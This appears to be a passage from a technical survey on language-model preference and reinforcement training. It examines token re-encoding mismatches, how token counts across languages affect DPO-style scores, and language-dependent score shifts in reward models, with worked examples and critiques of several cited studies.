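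Even those responses had only about 2.6 changed tokens on average. In every setting, changed tokens made up at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens, while the lowest rate in the splitting experiments was 3%. Re-encoding also mostly merged tokens instead of splitting them. Of 274 changed stretches, it merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in only 8. The large ratios therefore show how sensitive an update is, not how much damage ordinary re-encoding does.

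The effect on finished models is uncertain even at a high split rate. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K, each pair on one fixed set of sampled responses. In each pair, one model trained on the sampled tokens and the other trained on the same tokens with a tenth of them split. The model trained on unaltered tokens finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero.

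Their preregistered analysis dropped two pairs in which the unaltered arm finished below 10% accuracy, which gives a lead of 2.9 points with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. They rightly put less weight on this result, because the rule removes cases where the unaltered arm did badly. Chance also has a large effect in this setup. When two runs differed only in the order of their training batches, the gaps in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Neither arm sampled new responses during training, so the test doesn't cover feedback between the policy and its data. Like the studies of averaging, it used only checkable answers.

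### Passing token IDs through the pipeline

The remedy is to save the sampled token IDs and train on them, using the text only for scoring and display. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into NVIDIA's system for training agents that use tools over many turns.

The remedy matters most for such agents, because their programs often rebuild the whole conversation from text before each turn. This can change the text as well as the tokens. In Dong and Qin's constructed test cases, reapplying a chat template preserved the text in two of six, and rewriting a tool call with sorted fields or compacted spacing preserved it in none of nine.

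*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to join the turns of an agent that can make 300 or more tool calls per task. Before each turn, the program checks whether the saved tokens exactly match the start of the new prompt. If they do, it appends only the new material. If they differ only around the join, it trims a limited number of tokens there and checks again. If the response's tokens differ but its text is the same, the program keeps the sampled tokens rather than the re-encoded ones. Tool outputs and template text stay in the context with a mask value of 0.

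In an audit of 1,402 samples, Yang and colleagues found that none of the tokens that counted towards the loss had changed. The average gap between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities was 0.013, compared with 0.021 without the remedy. But they also made the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts, the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that process each token, so the improvement doesn't measure the benefit of token IDs alone.

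Saving token IDs can't remove all of that gap, because sampling and training programs do their arithmetic slightly differently and can give identical tokens different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that this difference alone can ruin a training run. With a standard sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With a sampler whose probabilities matched the trainer's exactly, it reached 0.753. A team that sees a gap in log-probabilities should compare the token IDs first, because if they match, the problem is numerical.

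### Auditing for changed tokens

Dong and Qin's audit is easy to repeat on any run that saves its token IDs. For each response, the program cuts the sampled IDs at the first control token, decodes them with the tokenizer's automatic space clean-up turned off, encodes the text again, and compares the new IDs with the originals. Also encoding the prompt and response together catches merges across their boundary. Two kinds of mismatch need separate counts. One occurs when the length limit cuts a response in the middle of a multi-byte character. The other occurs when a response spells out the name of a control token in ordinary text, which the tokenizer may turn into the real control token.

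The audit should count affected responses and affected tokens separately, since the same kind of data can have 5.2% of responses affected but only 0.08% of tokens. Recording where the first change falls is also worthwhile, because the earliest splits moved updates the most. The audit should encode the text again rather than search the sampled tokens for neighbours that the vocabulary could merge. In Dong and Qin's data, that search flagged 1,135 responses, of which only 168 had changed, and missed another 51 that had.

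For agents, the check has to compare the saved history with the rebuilt prompt at every turn, first as text and then as tokens. A difference in the text points to the template or the tool-call format. Strictly speaking, it is re-encoding only if the text is identical but the tokens differ. Nobody can recover the sampled tokens from a dataset that contains only text, so a team that plans to train on its own model's responses should save the token IDs during sampling.

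## Scoring responses in languages that need more tokens

Re-encoding a response changes a few tokens, but translating it can triple the token count. Training on several languages therefore means scoring the same content over very different numbers of tokens, which affects summed and averaged scores in opposite ways.

### Measuring fertility

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for 10 models on exam questions in 16 African languages. It reports a fertility of 2.8 for Swahili and 2.6 for Zulu.

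Words are an awkward unit for comparing languages. A single Swahili verb can express subject, tense, object and mood, so high fertility partly reflects long words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. For scoring, the ratio of token counts for translations of the same text is more useful. Lundin and colleagues cite work by Petrov and colleagues in which this ratio exceeded 15 for some pairs of languages.

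Fertility also depends on the tokenizer, because byte-pair encoding learns its merges from the text its developers supply. In the largest controlled study of this, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026), Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut trained 123 language models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, the models shared an architecture, a training corpus and a budget of training tokens, and differed only in the tokenizer. They measured bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-probability of a text divided by its length in bytes (lower is better).

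Within a language, tokenizers with higher fertility gave worse bits per byte. No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers were best for at least one. Part of the link with fertility comes from the token budget. If a tokenizer uses more tokens for a language, the model trains on less text in that language before the budget runs out. When a language was missing from the tokenizer's training data, the model typically trained on 18% less text in it. The link between fertility and bits per byte weakened once Meister and colleagues controlled for the amount of text.

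### The same content in 20 tokens and in 60

Suppose an answer takes 20 tokens in English and its translation takes 60 in Nepali, and preference training has made both versions more probable by the same factor. If the summed log-ratio is 0.6 in both languages, the average per token is 0.03 in English and 0.01 in Nepali. The second row of the table shows the scores if training has instead changed every token's log-probability by the same amount.

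| What training changed equally | English sum | Nepali sum | English average | Nepali average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole response | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Each token | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first row is what we would expect if the extra tokens are mostly forced. Suppose a tokenizer splits a Nepali word into three pieces, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.98. Most of the uncertainty is in the first piece, and the other two nearly follow from it. If training raises the first probability to 0.182 and leaves the others alone, the word's log-ratio is 0.6, the same as if the word had been a single token. Averaging over the three tokens reduces this to 0.2.

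*Limite 1B* divides by length to put both responses "on a per-token scale". This works if a token carries about the same amount of content in both responses, which is roughly true for two English answers but much less true for an English answer and a Nepali one.

In most datasets, both responses in a pair are in the same language, so an English score is never compared directly with a Nepali one. Token counts can still change how much weight a pair gets in the update. Suppose that in each language the chosen response's total log-ratio is 15 higher than the rejected one's, and that both responses have the token count given above for their language. Summing the log-ratios with a beta of 0.1 gives both pairs a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 0.18. Averaging them over tokens with a beta of 2, which is equivalent to summing with a beta of 0.1 at 20 tokens, leaves the English pair unchanged but gives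 the Nepali pair a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38.

Averaging gives smaller scores to languages that need more tokens, but it doesn't make the model learn less from them. The Nepali pair keeps about twice the weight of the English one after the policy has learned both preferences equally well. For Nepali, averaging is like running ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.033, which lets the policy drift further from the reference model.

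### When the totals are not comparable

The sum treats languages alike only if the total change is comparable, which the DPO loss does not guarantee. At the first update every token has a weight of 0.05, so the Nepali response contributes three times as many gradient terms as the English one. The effect of the extra terms depends on how predictable the extra tokens are, because the push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A forced piece with a probability of 0.98 receives a push of 0.001. If the model knows the language poorly and gives the same piece a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.025. The first row of the table therefore describes a language the model knows well, and the results for a language it knows poorly shift toward the second row.

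There is some evidence that the total log-probability of a sentence is comparable across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) evaluated 50 small models that another project had trained, each on one of ten languages, using translations of the same text and five vocabulary sizes per language. The summed log-probability of a translated sentence had no significant correlation with its number of tokens, characters or bytes. However, DPO sums log-ratios rather than raw log-probabilities, and two languages can have equal totals before preference training but change by different amounts during it.

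They are especially likely to do so if most of the preference data is in one language, or if the model saw little of the other language in earlier training. Lundin and colleagues found that accuracy on exam questions fell as fertility rose in all 50 of their regressions (one for each of 10 models and 5 subjects), and 12 of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. They point out that languages with high fertility also have little training data, so the regressions can't separate the two effects. This overlap matters for scoring because a model is often worst at predicting the languages that need the most tokens.

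Reducing a language's token count doesn't necessarily help a model predict its text. Meister and colleagues built a tokenizer whose training data favoured the languages that were rarest in the model's own training data. Tamil received the largest share, so its text needed fewer tokens. Yet the model's bits per byte for Tamil rose by 0.267, the largest increase among the 31 languages, and still rose by 0.14 when no training document repeated. They suspect that the model saw too little Tamil to learn what the added tokens meant. The difference between two models' total log-probabilities for the same Tamil sentence therefore can't be inferred from the difference in their token counts.

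Measuring the totals is better than assuming they match. A team can take a few hundred responses with good translations, compute each one's total log-ratio at several points in training, and compare the averages by language. *Apples to Apples?* found that comparisons of summed log-probabilities between English and German became stable at around 500 sentences. Log-ratios may need more sentences, because they start at zero and are still small early in training.

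### Penalties and limits counted in tokens

A per-token length penalty is also larger for the same content in high-fertility languages. Suppose a judge prefers an answer with one extra sentence, which takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Nepali. R-DPO with an alpha of 0.01 adds 0.2 to the English margin and 0.6 to the Nepali one. This amounts to assuming that judges would pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time in English and 65% in Nepali. With beta at 0.1, the penalty multiplies the longer answer's probability at the optimum by 0.135 in English and 0.0025 in Nepali. The model would then be noticeably terser in Nepali, even if the judges had the same taste in both languages.

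Dividing alpha by the ratio of token counts, which is three here, removes the difference. The ratio should come from translated text, for the same reasons that tokens per word is a poor guide.

Other settings have the same problem. D2PO's discount of 0.98 per position gives the end of the 20-token answer a weight of 0.67 and the end of its 60-token translation a weight of 0.30. A limit of 1,024 tokens holds a third as much content in Nepali, so more Nepali responses are truncated, and the resulting end-token errors are concentrated in that language. SamPO, LD-DPO and POET are less affected because they base their cut-off on the shorter response in each pair, and both responses are normally in the same language.

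### CAPO's case against both scores

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, a method paper from November 2025, hold that DPO's sum and SimPO's average both treat languages unequally. They argue that DPO gives a larger reward difference for a pair in English than for a similar pair in Nepali, and so favours languages with shorter token sequences or higher log-probabilities per token. Their objection to SimPO is that dividing by token count penalizes languages with longer sequences. CAPO drops the reference model, keeps the undivided log-probabilities and adds their ratio:

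$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y_w \mid x)-\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\log\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Beta is 0.1 and alpha, which has nothing to do with R-DPO's penalty, is 2.

The ratio is useful here because it stays the same when both log-probabilities grow by the same factor. Suppose the log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one in English, and three times as large, −120 and −150, in Nepali. The ratio is 0.8 in both languages. But the loss still includes the difference term, which contributes 1.0 in English and 3.0 in Nepali. Adding the ratio term brings the totals to 2.6 and 4.6, so the gap between the languages is still 2.0, the same as without the ratio.

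The ratio also works against the rest of the loss. Pokharel and colleagues say that it grows as the model comes to favour the chosen response. Both log-probabilities are negative, however, so in the formula as printed the ratio shrinks. If the chosen response's log-probability improves from −40 to −30, the difference term rises by 1.0 and the ratio term falls by 0.4. Differentiating the expression inside the brackets with respect to the chosen response's log-probability gives

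$$\beta + \frac{\alpha}{\log\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

With their settings, this is zero when the rejected response's log-probability is −20. It is negative when the rejected response is shorter or more predictable, and training would then make the chosen response *less* probable. The code used to produce the results may differ from the formula.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 800 preference pairs, 100 for translation from English into each of eight languages: Arabic, Italian, Dutch, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese, German and Chinese. The rejected response was a machine translation, and the chosen response was the same translation after a person corrected it. In one of the paper's two example pairs, the chosen and rejected responses are the same German sentence, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

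The table gives scores on a multilingual version of MT-Bench, with 80 samples per language and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Language | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
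| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO had the best average. On news summaries, it beat DPO in most languages, with win rates of 56% or more in Arabic, Ukrainian, Chinese and Spanish, but each of these rates is based on 50 articles. On instruction following, the clearest gain was in Japanese, where strict accuracy rose from 0.23 with DPO to 0.29.

In the main result, CAPO's "reward accuracy" beat DPO's by 16% on average across the eight training languages and English. This metric is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one, with no adjustment for the reference model. CAPO, unlike DPO, trains on this unadjusted log-probability. In one German example, the starting model scored the chosen translation 3.72 below the rejected one, and DPO narrowed the gap to 0.26. The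 pair still counts as an error, although DPO moved it 3.46 in the right direction and its implicit reward, which subtracts the starting gap, would rank the two translations correctly.

The design doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. Pokharel and colleagues don't report token counts, and no measurement supports their claim about Nepali, which isn't among the training languages. CAPO adds the ratio to DPO but also drops the reference model. They attribute the larger gains in Vietnamese, Arabic and Ukrainian to the chosen and rejected translations being less alike in those languages, which is a property of the data. SimPO's results also don't fit the idea that averaging mainly hurts languages that need many tokens. English should then have dropped least, but it dropped the most of the seven languages, from 7.83 to 6.49.

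### An English reward applied to other languages

Another experiment changes the context in which the model scores a response, but not the response itself. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from a Llama 3 model that had gone through DPO in English only. They used its implicit reward to rank answers in other languages, then trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt.

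They compared four ways of computing the reward. The first scores the answer given the English version of the instruction, with an added request to reply in the target language. The second uses the instruction in the answer's own language. The third translates the answer into English before scoring it. The fourth uses a separate reward model trained on multilingual human preferences instead of an implicit reward. They measured accuracy as agreement with GPT-4o on samples of 100 pairs per language.

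| Reward | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in the answer's language | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Answer translated into English | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Separate reward model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Averaged over the four other languages, the English instruction gives 0.65 and the native-language instruction 0.56. The formulas for these two rewards sum over the same response tokens and subtract the same kind of length penalty. Only the prompt differs. The gap therefore can't come from fertility, and points to what the model learned: its preferences came from English prompts, and its log-ratios are more informative after an English prompt. No divisor can put back information that the log-ratios don't contain. (The lead over the separate reward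 model, 0.65 against 0.62, could be chance with samples this small.)

The translated answers did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues attribute this to distortions from translation. Another possible cause is their formula, which sums log-ratios over the English translation but bases the length penalty on the original answer. If the original has three times as many tokens as the translation, the penalty is three times as large relative to the sum. They don't test whether this contributes.

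DICE sets the length penalty to minimize the average length difference between selected and rejected answers. In a multilingual dataset, the penalty should be set separately for each language, because a single setting can bring the overall difference to zero while the selected answers are longer than the rejected ones in one language and shorter in another.

Two rounds of this training raised the average win rate on a multilingual AlpacaEval by 12.72% and the length-controlled win rate by 5.97%. More than half of the apparent gain disappeared after adjustment for length.

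### Pairs with one response in each language

Token counts matter most when the two responses in a pair are in different languages, because the loss then compares a score in one language with a score in the other. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens in English, the rejected one has 600 in Nepali, and every token has a log-ratio of −0.01. With beta at 0.1, the summed margin is 0.4, or −0.4 if the labels are swapped. Both margins come from the difference in token counts, not from the content. Averaging makes the margin zero in both cases, but it creates a difference when the totals are equal. If each response has a total log-ratio of −6, the averages are −0.03 for the English response and −0.01 for the Nepali one.

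A difference in language can also increase the margin. Suppose the prompt and chosen response are in English and the rejected response is in French. The starting model might begin its answer in French 1% of the time. If training cuts the probability of the first French token from 0.01 to 0.0001, that token's log-ratio is −4.6 and the margin grows by 0.46. The pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.39, but the model has learned only to avoid French after an English prompt, which it was already doing. This can happen with either summing or averaging, though averaging reduces the effect in a long response.

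*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, May 2026) trained on a multilingual dataset in which the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt could be in different languages. The researchers translated 20,000 prompts into six European languages and sampled 64 answers per prompt in each language. They used a reward model to pick the best answer as chosen and one about two standard deviations below the mean as rejected. Each language was chosen about as often as it was rejected, so the data didn't simply teach the model to prefer English. Training used standard DPO with a beta of 0.1, and the paper describes no correction for length or language. The French, Italian and Spanish texts had consistently more tokens than the Danish, Dutch and German ones.

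The table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on a set of European benchmarks. The first column shows results from training on one language at a time. The other columns use the multilingual dataset and vary only the language of the prompt.

| Language | One language only | Prompt matches chosen | Prompt language random | Prompt matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
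| German | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Except in Italian, where the paper attributes the different result to a small, noisy set of tests, the prompt should be in the same language as the chosen response. If it matches the rejected response instead, the fault is in the data rather than the arithmetic, because the pair rewards answering in the wrong language and any scoring rule that follows the labels will train the model to do so.

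With the prompt matched to the chosen response, mixing languages did no obvious harm compared with training on one language at a time, which is mildly reassuring about the sum. But the multilingual run also had more data, and its languages all use the Latin script and differ much less in token count than English and Nepali do. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how token counts affected the margins. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge or comprehension, so they probably wouldn't detect a change in the length of the model's answers in each language.

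### Tokens, characters, bytes or a baseline

The number of bytes in a response doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but it does depend on the script. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, and three for most Chinese characters and Bengali letters. In the test set that Meister and colleagues used, the same sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. Dividing a total log-ratio of 0.6 by these averages gives 0.0048 per byte in Chinese, 0.0038 in German and 0.0017 in Bengali, so Chinese would score nearly three times as high as Bengali for the same change.

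Dividing the score by the number of characters removes the encoding problem, but writing systems still differ in how many characters a sentence takes. At three bytes per character, the Chinese sentences have about 41 characters, compared with roughly 155 for German, so the Chinese score per character would be almost four times the German one.

*Apples to Apples?* found that dividing log-probability by text length makes longer texts look better predicted, whether length is measured in tokens, bytes or characters. Across the small models, the rank correlation between a language's score (lower is better) and its length was −0.93 for tokens, −0.94 for bytes and −0.81 for characters. The same bias appeared in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Russian scored best of four languages per token, despite making up little of the training data, because the tokenizer cut it into many small pieces. Chinese scored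 worst per byte and per character, although it had the second-largest share of the data. Only the total log-probability, not divided by length, ranked the languages in line with their training data.

A per-language baseline is the remaining option. Let $f$ be the number of tokens a language needs for a set of translated texts, divided by the number English needs. The averaged score becomes

$$\frac{\beta f}{|y|}\sum_t a_t$$

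For the Nepali answer, $f$ is 3 and the score before multiplying by beta is 3 × 0.6/60, or 0.03, the same as in English. This is length-normalized DPO with a separate beta for each language. It still corrects for length differences between two Nepali answers, and it removes the difference in scores between Nepali and English. But it assumes that the case in the first row of the earlier table holds. If training instead changes each token equally, multiplying by $f$ turns equal averages of 0.01 into 0.01 for English and 0.03 for Nepali.

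The baseline could also come from the model. *Apples to Apples?* describes a measure called Information Parity, which divides the log-probability of an English text by the log-probability of its translation. This measure adjusts for how well the model predicts text in a language before preference training, but it does not directly measure how much that training then changes the model.

| Score | Equal across languages if | Use so far |
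|---|---|---|
| Sum | Training changes whole responses equally | Multilingual DPO, including CroCo |
| Average per token | Training changes each token equally | SimPO in the CAPO experiments |
| Average per character | Languages need equally many characters | Evaluation; DICE uses a character penalty to select pairs |
| Average per byte | Languages need equally many bytes | Evaluation |
| Average with a token baseline | Whole responses change equally and $f$ fits the texts | A proposal |
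| Score scaled by Information Parity | Changes are proportional to raw log-probabilities | Evaluation; a proposal for training |

When both responses are in the same language, the choice between dividing the score by tokens, characters or bytes matters much less, because the responses share a script and a tokenizer. Using characters or bytes still makes it easier to compare runs with different tokenizers, because the divisor stays the same.

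### Choosing a score for a multilingual run

I would start with the undivided sum when both responses are in the same language. The forced-token argument and the evaluation evidence both support this, though neither establishes what happens to log-ratios. If length differences within each language make averaging necessary, I would set beta for each language from its median token count, because a single beta calibrated on the pooled data will be too weak for languages that need more tokens.

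Preference pairs whose responses are in different languages are harder to justify than pairs in one language. They save annotation work only if the reward model's scores are comparable across languages, and they let the model widen the margin just by favoring one language. A team that uses them should write the prompt in the same language as the chosen response. It should also log the margin with the first few tokens excluded and compare it with the full margin, to see how much comes from the choice of language.

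Whichever score is used, the log should include the average log-ratio per response, the pair weight, the output length and the share of truncated responses separately for each language, because pooled figures will mostly reflect the language with the most data.

A direct test of tokenization would train two models that differ only in their tokenizers on the same preference pairs in the same language. The models Meister and colleagues trained nearly fit this test. If the total log-ratios agreed across tokenizers while the token counts differed, the case for using the sum would be much stronger.

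## Testing reward models for language-dependent scores

A separate reward model doesn't add up token log-probabilities, so a language's token count doesn't enter the score directly. The score can still depend on the language, and the usual accuracy test can't detect this dependence.

### How a constant shift escapes the accuracy test

A reward model converts the prompt and response into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and its last layer combines them into one score. The representation reflects the language as well as the content, so a text can score higher in Hindi than in English. Suppose the model adds 4 points to every Hindi score. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the extra points cancel within a pair of Hindi responses, and training on such pairs does nothing to remove them. The table shows an invented example:

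| Language | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Responses above a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1 | −3 | 2 | None |
| Hindi | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both |

The model ranks both pairs correctly and with equal confidence, but a filter that keeps only responses scoring above zero would reject every English response and accept every Hindi one.

Multilingual tests of reward models mostly measure ranking. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate English preference pairs into more than 20 languages, then had people check the translations and removed faulty items. A model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one in the same language. Reward models with a numerical output did more than 8% worse on average than in English, and prompted judges did 3% worse. The benchmark can therefore show that a model ranks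 responses less accurately in another language, but adding a constant to every Hindi score would not change the results.

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that GPT-5 picked the better answer 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. These figures don't show whether GPT-5 would grade Kazakh answers more generously than English ones.

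### The same responses in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared the scores themselves. They used the English benchmark and its M-RewardBench translations, with 100 items per language for each of four task types: chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. Four evaluators were reward models, and four were language models prompted to grade from 1 to 5. The evaluators graded only the rejected responses, whose scores were more spread out.

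The prompted judges gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models' scores, rescaled to make them comparable, were highest in Greek (0.54) and lowest in English (−0.54). Differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators. The reward models' scores had a rank correlation of −0.81 with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Languages with less text online thus tended to score higher, with exceptions such as Indonesian, which scored below French.

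Zhou and colleagues tested how this would affect a filter by setting one threshold per model and task at the median score. Averaged over the four reward models, the acceptance rates of the most and least accepted languages differed by 43.0 percentage points on harder chat and 33.4 across all tasks. On safety prompts, the filter using Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones, although the model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. One of the prompts was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. The rejected response, written as if the premise were true, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, yet the model ranked the pair correctly in both languages.

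The shift isn't a single constant per language. Skywork-Gemma-27B gave English the highest average of any language on reasoning and the lowest on safety.

When a test uses only rejected responses, higher scores in one language have another possible explanation. A model that is worse at telling good responses from bad ones in that language may score the bad ones too high and the good ones too low. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 6 and −6 in English but 4 and −4 in Hindi. The rejected response gains 2 points, although the pair's average is still 0 and the ranking is still correct. Some of the data fit this explanation. Hebrew had the second-highest average among the reward models, and one of them ranked only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly, compared with 97% in English. Scores for the chosen responses would show how much of the effect is a shift that applies to good and bad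 responses alike.

### Does uncertainty explain the shift?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a reward model scores text more leniently when it is less certain what good text in that language looks like. They measure uncertainty mainly by the response's negative summed log-probability under the language model on which each reward model was built. Languages with higher values on this measure had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when averaged over all four reward models. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

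The sum is hard to separate from the token count. For one Llama-based model, it averaged 9,441 in Hebrew, 2.6 times the English average of 3,603. Per token, the averages were almost equal, at 33.97 and 33.52, so nearly all of the difference came from Hebrew's extra tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that dividing by the token count hides real uncertainty, because an unfamiliar language is both harder to predict and split into more pieces. That is possible, but the calculation probably contains an error, since guessing at random among 200,000 tokens would give only 12.2 per token, far below 33.

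Measures that don't use token probabilities also support the uncertainty explanation. For two prompted judges, the researchers sampled five written judgments per response and measured how much they differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement had higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. One reward model predicts five separate qualities of a response, and disagreement among these predictions correlated with the score at 0.73. This result is weaker evidence because the model builds its score from the same five predictions.

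Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the score differences between languages. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task, language still helped to predict the score after the researchers controlled for summed uncertainty. Because that sum mostly tracks token count, the result also suggests that token count alone can't explain the differences.

A reward model could still favour languages that need more tokens if it had learned to prefer responses with more tokens, but the results for harder chat prompts don't fit that explanation well. For both Llama-based reward models, responses with higher sums tended to score lower within a language, while languages with higher sums tended to score higher. A general preference for more tokens should push both in the same direction. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a longer response in one language usually says more, while a translation into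 a language that needs more tokens says the same thing.

Tokenization therefore remains a possible cause, but the study doesn't establish it. A direct test would be to split some tokens of an English response in two, as Dong and Qin did for policy updates, and check whether the reward model's score changes. The score may also change because such splits were rare in the model's training data. Training reward models that differ only in their tokenizers would better isolate the effect of tokenization, but it would take more compute.

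### Findings that point the other way

Other studies have found a preference for English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which shows that they favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the question's language.

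Zhou, Luo and colleagues also found that judges mildly preferred answers that were easier for them to predict, the opposite of the uncertainty effect above. However, the researchers averaged log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, and their judges compared two answers instead of grading one.

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept each prompt in its original language and scored translations of the response into ten languages. Two of the reward models tended to favour English responses. However, most of the responses were in a different language from the prompt, and may have deserved a lower score for that reason.

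Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, showed four judges the same good answer in English and in Chinese. The judges declared a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of comparisons, and otherwise chose Chinese more often than English. Translating whole comparisons from English into Chinese changed 11.1% to 14.4% of the judgments. For comparison, swapping the order of the two English answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments and 9.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

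These findings can all be true because each test changes something different. Zhou and colleagues changed the language of the prompt and response together, and for prompted judges they also changed the language of the grading instructions, so any of these changes could have caused the shift. In the other studies, a judge could see two languages side by side, or a response in a different language from its prompt. A preference for English in those settings doesn't predict which language gets the higher score when each response is graded alone.

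Scores on a model's own responses can hide a language-dependent shift in the reward model's scoring. In the CROCO experiments, Zhang and colleagues found similar average rewards across languages, but the responses weren't translations of one another. If the policy wrote worse answers in one language and the reward model scored that language more leniently, the two effects could cancel out. This didn't undermine CROCO's method, which needed only reliable rankings within each language.

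### A test with parallel responses

A better test uses a few hundred preference pairs from the tasks that matter, with the prompt and both responses translated and checked by fluent speakers. The reward model scores every version. For each language, let $\Delta_w$ be the average change from the English score for chosen responses and $\Delta_l$ the average change for rejected ones. Then

$$\text{shift}=\frac{\Delta_w+\Delta_l}{2}, \qquad \text{change in margin}=\Delta_w-\Delta_l$$

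If chosen responses gain 1 point and rejected ones gain 3, the shift is 2 and the margin shrinks by 2. In the earlier example, where scores of 6 and −6 became 4 and −4, the shift is zero and the margin shrinks by 4.

Comparing each response with its own translation also makes the estimate more precise. With the spread of scores and the overlap between languages that Zhou and colleagues report, the score differences would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, so the standard error would be about 0.3 with 100 items and 0.15 with 400.

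Three additions make the result easier to interpret:

- **Round-trip English.** Translating the English text into another language and back shows how much translation itself changes the score. This matters because English was the only untranslated language in the 23-language study, and also the one that reward models scored lowest.
- **Mixed prompts and responses.** Scoring all four combinations of English and translated prompts and responses shows which of the two causes the shift.
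- **Separate results by task.** Skywork-Gemma's opposite results on reasoning and safety would partly cancel in an overall average.

The team should also report acceptance rates at any threshold it plans to use. A shift of 2 points can change many decisions if scores cluster near the threshold, but it hardly matters if few scores are close to it.

### When the shift affects training

A constant shift cancels in some uses of the score but not in others.

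| Use of the score | Effect of a constant shift |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses in one language | None |
| GRPO with every response to a prompt in one language | None |
| One baseline for prompts in several languages, each answered in its own language | Noisier updates, but no change on average |
| Choosing between responses in different languages | Favours the higher-scoring language |
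| GRPO with several languages in one group | Favours the higher-scoring language |
| Keeping responses above a fixed score | Keeps more in the higher-scoring language |

GRPO is especially sensitive to language-dependent rewards when a group contains answers in more than one language. Suppose a group has four equally good answers, two in English with a reward of 0 and two in Hindi with a reward of 3. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the English answers have an advantage of −1 and the Hindi answers have an advantage of 1, so training pushes the policy towards Hindi. The advantages would be the same if the Hindi reward were only 0.03. Differences in quality within the group would dilute the effect, but a small shift can still matter when the answers would otherwise have similar rewards.

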